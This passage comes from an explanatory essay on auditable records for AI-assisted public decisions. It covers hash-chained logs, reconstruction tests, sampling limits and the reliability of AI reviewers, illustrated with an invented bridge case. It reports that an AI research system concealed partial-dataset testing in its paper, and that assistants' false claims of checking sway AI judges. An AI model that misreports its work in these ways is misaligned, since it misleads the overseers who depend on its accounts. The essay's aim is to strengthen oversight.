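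Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It adds the number in the new entry to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. It starts from zero and treats 9:52 as 952.

| Entry in the invented log | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool retrieved 12 documents | (0 + 12) × 37 = 444 | 444 |
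| 2. The brief proposed a limit of 7 tonnes | (444 + 7) × 37 = 16,687 | 687 |
| 3. The engineer approved at 9:52 | (687 + 952) × 37 = 60,643 | 643 |

Suppose someone later changes 7 tonnes to 10. The second calculation now gives 16,798, so the fingerprint should be 798, but the log still shows 687. If they correct that too, the third entry's fingerprint is wrong, since it should now be 750 instead of 643. With SHA-256, the real function that Ojewale and colleagues use, nobody can in practice find a different entry that gives the same fingerprint.

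He could still recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards, and the chain would look intact again. He could also cut entries off the end. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can use the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but their working version starts from a fixed public word and has no secret key, so anyone able to rewrite the file could also rebuild the chain. Giving the latest fingerprint to someone outside the organisation guards against this, and their wider design allows for it. If the county's external auditor received "643" by email that evening, a chain ending in 750 would reveal the change.

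Schneier and Kelsey describe a stronger method in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging computer protects each entry with a secret key, then calculates the next key from it and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the computer can't forge earlier entries, because their keys have been destroyed. The intruder can still control all later entries and delete old ones, although a trusted second computer will later detect the deletions.

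Someone also has to check the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, proposes a system in which auditors repeatedly challenge the log's keeper to prove that entries are still present and that the log agrees with its earlier state. Few AI systems keep records that auditors could check this way. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on a scale that runs from no protection to append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. It finds that only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

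Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry unnoticed since the outside party received its fingerprint. If the engineer writes that she read the whole inspection report, the chain preserves that sentence whether or not it is true. The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, lists completeness as something it does not attempt. In the toy example, the first fingerprint is 444 whether or not the folder contained an unread memo.

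False entries are a realistic worry. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues that asked 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed changes in their organisation called the changes positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing or content.

### The bridge record, completed

If the invented county had used this design, the engineer would have written her view before making the request, and the unread memo would have delayed her approval from 9:52 until the afternoon. The entries below are also invented, but the fields can serve as a template.

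| Field | Entry for the invented bridge | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Open to vehicles under 7 tonnes until 30 September | Engineer |
| What it does not establish | That the girder is sound, or that 7 tonnes is safe after that date | Engineer |
| Authority | County engineer, under the county's bridge safety rules | Form, checked by engineer |
| View before the request, 9:05 | "Probably open with a limit. Repair can wait 20 months, fairly unsure. Any crack growth would worry me." | Engineer, unaided |
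| Request, 9:14 | Full text, asking for a weight limit that would let the bridge stay open | Software |
| Sources available | 40 documents, with version numbers | Document store |
| Sources used | 12 retrieved, of which the brief cites 7 | Tool's log |
| Sources not retrieved | 28 listed; engineer opened the February memo and the deck drawings | Software, then engineer |
| Model and settings | Name and version saved; vendor's standing instructions not available | Software |
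| Drafts and edits | First draft at 9:15 said the crack was stable and repair could wait 60 months; second draft at 10:40 included the memo | Version history |
| Claims checked | Five; four supported, "crack stable" contradicted by the memo | Tool suggests passages, engineer checks |
| Options | Full closure, a single lane, the weight limit; the request had left out closure, and the meeting discussed it | AI may draft from meeting notes, engineer corrects |
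| Reasons | "The limit cuts the load enough on the page 4 figures. Repair is booked for August. Closing adds 25 minutes for ambulances. I also didn't want another row with the hauliers." | Engineer, unaided |
| What changed her mind | "Now 12 months, not 20. It was the memo. I stopped trusting the 60." | Engineer, unaided |
| Dissent | "Cracks speed up as they get longer. I would close it until we have another reading." | Colleague, unaided |
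| What would reverse it | Close the same day at 70 mm, or if the crack grows more than 1 mm in a week; inspector measures every Monday | Engineer, unaided |
| Approval, 15:40 | Signature; latest fingerprint sent to the external auditor | Engineer, then software |

An outsider could challenge this decision without asking anyone what happened. The crack grew by 2 millimetres in the three months between the November report and the February memo. At that rate it would grow the remaining 8 millimetres to the closure point in another 12 months, which matches the engineer's revised estimate. The calculation assumes that the crack grows steadily, and her colleague objected that it won't. Someone who thinks the engineer made a mistake can point to that assumption and look up the Monday measurements to see when she should have acted.

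The record doesn't make the decision right, and Brandes doesn't require it to. The record also depends on the engineer's honesty. Many people in her position would leave out the sentence about the hauliers, and nothing else in the file would reveal the omission.

### Which fields AI may draft

A useful test separates fields that hold information about the case from those that hold evidence of what a person thought. AI can safely help with much of the case information. It can suggest passages to check, list the options from a meeting transcript or turn the signed reasons into a letter the haulier can understand. It may make mistakes, but someone can check its work against a source.

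If a tool drafts the engineer's early view, her reasons, the fact that changed her mind or the point at which she would reverse the decision, those fields have no value as evidence, even if she agrees with every word. The same goes for a colleague's dissent, because in the drafting experiments AI versions made hesitant writers sound surer than they were.

*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, from the British government's Government Communications, describes how easily a reviewer can accept a ready-made reason. In one of its invented cases, a manager must check an AI tool's scores for job applicants, each of which comes with a short rationale. The rationales all sound plausible, so she changes nothing, and she assumes that her employer wouldn't provide an unreliable tool. The case isn't evidence of how often this happens, but a "reasons" box that is already filled in would encourage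 the same response.

A ban on AI help could be unfair to people who have dyslexia or are working in a second language. They should be able to dictate or have software correct their spelling, as long as the file keeps their original words. AI can also comment once the engineer has finished, perhaps by pointing out that she gave no figure for reversing the decision. She can then add one and record when she added it. The county can't prove that she wrote unaided, but if it asks for only two or three plain sentences, she has little to gain from using AI.

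### What it costs, and when a short record is better

There are no published measurements of this kind of record, so the following estimate for the bridge uses assumptions that an organisation should replace with its own.

| Task | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Early view | Three sentences | 3 |
| Reading the list of unretrieved documents | 28 titles, 10 seconds each | 5 |
| Opening those that look relevant | 2 documents, 2 minutes each | 4 |
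| Checking claims | 5 claims, 2 minutes each | 10 |
| Options, reasons and reversal point | Short answers | 10 |
| Colleagues' agreement or dissent | 2 people, 3 minutes each | 6 |
| Closing the file | Signature and final check | 2 |
| Total | | 40 |

For 100 such decisions a year, this comes to about 67 hours, or $4,000 if an hour of staff time costs $60.

Storage costs almost nothing by comparison. If the 40 documents average 5 megabytes each and the prompts, drafts and logs add another 2, one record takes up about 200 megabytes, and a year's 100 records take up about 20 gigabytes. At an assumed 30 cents per gigabyte per year, keeping them would cost about $6 a year. Logging should hardly slow the tool down, since *Agent Flight Recorder* sets a design goal of less than a thousandth of a second per event.

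Forty minutes is still a lot of time. In the Home Office pilot, an AI summary saved caseworkers 23 minutes on each asylum interview, so a record like this would take more time than the summary saved. About 19 of the 40 minutes are spent reading the list, opening documents and checking claims, which a careful decision-maker should do anyway. The other 21 are spent making the record itself. That extra time seems justified for a decision that could send someone back to persecution or leave traffic running over a cracked girder, but an organisation can't promise a full record if it is relying on saving all 23 minutes.

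If the county made 5,000 routine decisions a year, full records would take more than 3,300 hours, roughly the working year of two people. A short record might take three minutes each time, or 250 hours a year. It would hold the decision, the name and date, a link to the exact version of the brief, one sentence on the reasons and one on what would change the decision. Software teams already use something similar, called an architecture decision record. Brandes describes it as a short document giving a decision's context, status and consequences, which the team keeps on file even after a later decision replaces it.

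The short form is better for decisions that are easy to reverse or leave little room for judgement. It takes less work, and people who have to fill in 17 fields about a repainting job will learn to paste in standard answers, which they may then also do when the job is a cracked girder. A short record also suits sensitive files, such as asylum cases, where keeping version numbers and document fingerprints may be safer than keeping extra copies, provided that the originals are kept for as long as the law requires and later readers need them.

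In an emergency, even three minutes may be too long to wait. If the girder in our example starts to buckle, the engineer should close the bridge at once and write down her reasons that evening, noting the actual time she wrote them. A later reader can allow for a few hours' delay if the record shows it. Once the auditor has that day's fingerprint, nobody can add a better explanation the next month and pass it off as one she wrote that day.

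## How can a record be tested before it is needed?

Every field in the invented bridge record has an entry, but a stranger still might not be able to use it. The county can find out by asking a stranger to use the record while the engineer still works there. If the stranger fails, the engineer can explain what is missing, and the county can change the form before the next decision.

### The reconstruction test

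The county first picks a recent decision at random. It does this after the engineer has signed, because she might write a better record than usual if she expected a test. Within a day, someone from outside her team asks her the six questions without showing her the file, and the county's external auditor keeps her answers sealed. (Records law may entitle others to see these notes, so the county shouldn't promise her that nobody will.)

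A few months later, a bridge engineer from another county receives only the file. He answers the same six questions, cites the page that supports each answer, and writes down the strongest objection he can find to the decision. A second reviewer does the same separately. The auditor then unseals the notes, and someone who knows neither reviewer compares the answers.

The sealed notes can't be the answer key for every question. The engineer doesn't know about a document that she and the tool both missed, so someone with access to the whole folder has to work out what the brief left out. The document store's log is also better evidence of which files she opened than her memory is.

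Each answer can then pass or fail, as in these invented examples.

| Reviewer's answer | Answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The February memo changed her mind" | She said the same | Pass |
| "She considered no other options; the form says so" | She said the same | Pass |
| "The file doesn't show whether anyone considered closure" | The meeting discussed closure | Fail, with a visible gap |
| "Nobody considered closure" | The meeting discussed closure | Serious fail |

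A confident wrong answer is the worst result, because a later reader has no reason to look further. Blank fields make such answers more likely, since an empty "options" box could mean either that nobody considered alternatives or that nobody wrote them down. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires audit records to distinguish absence of evidence from evidence of absence.

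A file passes if both reviewers get all six answers right and at least one of them can state an objection specific enough for someone to investigate. This standard is strict, and an organisation might reasonably accept less from a short record, but it should decide what it will accept before anyone unseals the notes.

Several researchers have used easier tests than asking an independent person to reconstruct a decision from the record. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) defines reconstructability by what an independent engineer could determine, but calculates it from whether a log contains an action, the alternatives and a rationale. *Brain API* (2026) tests two kinds of record against six audit questions and reports that all six can be answered from its own design, but only two from an ordinary log. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*,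 ran software over one worked example from each of six vendors' tools for AI agents. Completeness scores ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the vendor.

Such checks are quick and worth running, but they don't involve an outside reader, and Brandes's format check accepted records whose main fields were blank. Readers can also reveal needs that designers missed. Four practitioners who examined records of AI-assisted audits for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) needed to know what the audit had covered and how it had produced its findings, in addition to a summary of the failures.

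### Why agreement between reviewers isn't proof

Two reviewers may agree because they read the same misleading file. The two invented timelines for the bridge left identical files, so careful reviewers would probably agree that the brief had persuaded the engineer, even in the timeline where she had already decided.

The second reviewer is still useful because if the reviewers disagree, either the file is ambiguous or one of them misread it. A third reader can help find out which.

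Simple agreement rates can also flatter a test in which almost every file passes. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each pass 90% of files, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5 (0.09 ÷ 0.18).

Even a kappa of 1 would show only agreement, not truth. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) reports its human reviews as counts of agreement because it had no answer key independent of human judgement. The sealed notes partly fill that gap for the county, but the engineer may have been mistaken about her own reasons even within a day of signing. A pass shows that the file conveys the evidence she had and the account she gave at the time, but it doesn't prove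 that her account was right.

### How many files to test

The county should draw its sample from the bridge orders it has issued, not from its folder of decision records. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that human reviewers accepted 98.75% of 400 decision records extracted from longer texts as properly identified. But it acknowledges that sampling existing records can't show how many decisions the extraction missed. Likewise, an order with no record is a failure the county would never find by sampling records.

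If a fraction *p* of all files would fail, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, all 30 files in a sample would pass only about 4% of the time. With a rate of 5%, they would all pass about 21% of the time, so even if all 30 pass, one file in every 20 could still be unusable.

The conventional 95% limit is the failure rate at which a sample would show no failures only 5% of the time. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of files sampled. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened. The last column below assumes that two reviewers each spend two hours on every file.

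| Files tested, all passing | Failure rate could still be as high as | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40 |
| 30 | 10% | 120 |
| 60 | 5% | 240 |
| 100 | 3% | 400 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,200 |

If one of the 30 files fails, the limit rises to about 15%.

The invented county makes 100 such decisions a year, so it would need three years' files to reach 300, and the tool would probably change in the meantime. A small organisation therefore can't realistically show that 99% of its records are usable. It can find out with fairly little work whether unusable records are common, and a first sample of ten may be enough to show that they are if four fail. For a single year's 100 decisions, 30 clean files would rule out more than eight failures, which is slightly better than the table suggests because the sample is a large share of the total.

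### Planting an omission

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers notice every failure, but omissions are the failures they are most likely to miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found accidental omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted medical notes and invented content in 11.5%.

The county can measure how well its reviewers catch omissions by giving them an altered copy of a good file. Staff delete every mention of the crack's growth from the brief and later entries, but leave the February memo among the source documents, because without it nobody could find the omission. Some reviewers should get unaltered copies so that the county can also count false alarms. Staff must label the altered copies and keep them away from the real records.

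Deleting a fact cleanly is hard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove single facts from clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed checking. The others failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The missing fact also has to matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but doctors left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes they wrote by hand for the same cases.

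Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI-evaluation company Composo, built their notes to test whether a second AI model could check the first one's work. They gave the judging models complete notes and flawed copies, and counted how often the flawed copy got the lower score. Across eight versions of the judge, this happened 79% to 94% of the time when the copy contained an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Random guessing would score 50%.

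Changing the wording of the request or taking several votes didn't make the judges usable. Having the AI list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the best version still flagged only 36.9% of the incomplete notes. It also wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

People may not catch omissions much better than AI judges do. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The doctors caught factual errors at a similar rate, so unlike the AI judges, they weren't notably worse at spotting missing facts than wrong ones.

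A clean sample is weaker evidence when reviewers miss planted omissions. If they find only a third of the planted omissions and report none in 30 real files, the limit for undetected omissions is nearly 30%, three times the one in the table. This assumes that real omissions are about as hard to find as planted ones.

### Can an AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer could solve the problem of cost by reading 300 files in an afternoon. But it would also have to read the first tool's account of its own work, and such accounts often include the claim that the tool checked everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these claims affect an AI reviewer.

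One experiment used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half the time the assistant recommended a suitable restaurant, and otherwise it recommended one that broke exactly one of the user's requirements, such as price. Five models accepted or rejected the recommendation after seeing either no account of how the assistant had reached it or one of three accounts with increasingly strong claims about checking. When the recommendation was wrong, the strongest account included a false claim that the assistant had re-examined the requirement the restaurant broke.

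The study produced 4,551 usable judgements. The reviewers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level, but with the claims added they also rejected more of the good ones. For the most affected model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, wrongful rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the strongest claims. They rose much less for two Anthropic models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

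A single accuracy score would hide what happened, because a reviewer can get worse in two separate ways. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad work from good. The decision threshold, which Chen and colleagues call the criterion, is how much doubt it takes before the reviewer rejects something. Both come from the hit rate (the share of bad work rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good work rejected):

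sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Suppose a reviewer rejects 84% of bad files and 16% of good ones. Her sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her criterion is 0. A second reviewer rejects 98% of bad files and 50% of good ones. His sensitivity is also about 2, but his criterion is −1 because he rejects files much more readily. With equal numbers of good and bad files, her accuracy is 84% and his is 74%, although both tell good files from bad equally well.

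Chen and colleagues found that accuracy across the five models fell from 80% to 70% as the claims became stronger, while sensitivity didn't fall. A different threshold might fix the drop in accuracy, but a more capable model wouldn't necessarily do so.

Much of the problem came from poor labelling. In the main condition, the reviewers couldn't tell which restaurant each customer was describing. Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced Qwen's wrongful rejections under the strongest claims from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, wrongful rejections rose with the strength of the claims, starting from 25% with no account. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify these errors, since it averaged about 94 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

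In the study, the models could always see the review that disproved a bad recommendation. Claims of checking didn't make them ignore that evidence, but the study didn't test what happens when evidence is left out. In the invented bridge example, a brief that claims a full check of the folder might still lead an AI reviewer to miss a memo it never sees. The study also covered only restaurants and had no human reviewers.

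A county could sensibly use an AI reviewer to choose which files people should read first. It should test the AI on files known to be good as well as files with planted omissions, and report hits and false alarms separately. If the AI rejects half the good files, engineers will waste time repairing sound records and soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

### Measuring the brief's influence

When engineers record estimates, the weight on advice measures how far a brief changed their estimates. When the choice is between closing a bridge and keeping it open, the county can instead count how often an engineer's first view differed from the brief's recommendation, and in how many of those cases she then adopted it.

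Suppose this happened in 30 of 40 invented cases, or 75%. The brief may not have caused all 30 changes, since she also had time to think and may have read the inspection report herself. The county needs to know what engineers do without a brief. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews trials that compare decisions made with and without algorithmic help, either between groups of people or by the same people.

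The county could run this test on practice cases. Engineers write down a first view, study the documents for the same length of time and decide, while the tool drafts a brief they don't see. If 10 of 40 engineers who first disagreed with the unseen brief reach its conclusion anyway, that is 25%, compared with 75% among those who read it. Reading the brief would then account for about 50 percentage points. Some of the practice cases should have known answers, so the county can check whether the brief moved engineers toward the right decision.

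The early view can also improve the reconstruction test. The county can remove that view from some reviewers' copies and ask them whether the engineer changed her mind. If they can't tell, or guess wrong, the county has direct evidence that the early view was worth the three minutes she spent writing it.

### A trial that nobody seems to have run

No published field trial appears to have tested whether outsiders can reconstruct real AI-assisted decisions from the files. The closest work comes from laboratories where AI agents help run experiments and leave complete transcripts.

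*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents. An AI pipeline then used the transcripts to build chains linking decisions to the ideas and findings behind them. A human annotator and two models from a different company checked samples of these chains, counting a chain as correct only if every link was right, including who did what. The annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of the chains, and the models confirmed 79% to 94%. Luthra and colleagues say that neither people nor models should be treated as ground truth.

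This is encouraging, but conditions were unusually good. The agents communicated in writing and the system saved every message, whereas the engineer in the bridge example talked to her colleagues in a meeting. The researchers were also auditing their own experiments, and they don't report comparing the results with sealed notes from the scientist.

Ordinary archives contain less detail. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) tried to reconstruct how people had used a microscope between 2023 and 2026, and explains that laboratories usually keep data files, timestamps and workstation histories, while detailed sample histories often stay with the users. In work on microscope records cited by Luthra and colleagues, Kalinin and colleagues could not fully recover the reasons for decisions afterwards. Choices that software makes by a fixed rule are much easier to reconstruct. *Hierarchical automation of scanning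 probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) recalculated 11 of 13 measurement positions exactly from stored data. But no stored formula would reproduce an engineer's preference for a weight limit over closure.

A proper reconstruction trial would be feasible. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers a partial model. It studied court rulings against people who didn't respond to a claim. Each participant reviewed 12 case files, with ten minutes for each, and the researchers compared the answers with a prepared key. The software marked any requirement a participant hadn't reached as satisfied. A reconstruction trial should instead count unanswered questions as failures.

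Several public bodies could contribute 120 decisions that staff make after reading AI-written briefs. Staff would keep the usual file for a random half of the decisions and a full record, like the one for the bridge, for the other half. An interviewer would put the six questions to each decision-maker within a day and seal the answers. Six months later, two outsiders would try to reconstruct each decision. Someone who didn't know which type of file they had used would score their answers.

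That makes 240 reviews. If 30 reviewers did eight each and spent an hour on every file, the reviewing would cost $14,400 at $60 an hour. About 42 files of each type would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 70%. The remaining files are included because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Staff would know they were taking part, so their records would probably be better than usual, and the pass rates might be too high.

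It would also be worth giving a few reviewers only the brief and the signed decision. Comparing them with reviewers who also have the logs and drafts would show how much those records help and whether they are worth keeping. Such material can reveal what a final document leaves out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an AI research system that tested a method on part of a dataset and didn't disclose this in its final paper. The researchers found out by reading the code.

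### What audit committees are told to ask

An organisation can test its own files without waiting for a trial, but someone has to ask for the results. In British public bodies, the audit and risk assurance committee could do this. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, suggests questions for these committees in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026).

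Some of the questions committees could ask are relevant to decision records: whether the organisation has documented principles on transparency and traceability, whether it has assurance about where its data came from, and whether it is dealing with the risks of overreliance and the loss of "corporate memory". No question covers whether an outsider could reconstruct an individual decision, so a ministry could truthfully report that it has a traceability policy even if none of its files would make that possible.

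A pilot is the best opportunity to test the record. For pilots, the guide suggests asking how the organisation will measure success and how it will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a tool. A committee could also require outsiders to reconstruct 30 of the pilot's decisions from the record before every caseworker gets the tool. If managers report that all 30 passed, the committee should ask how many planted omissions the same reviewers found.
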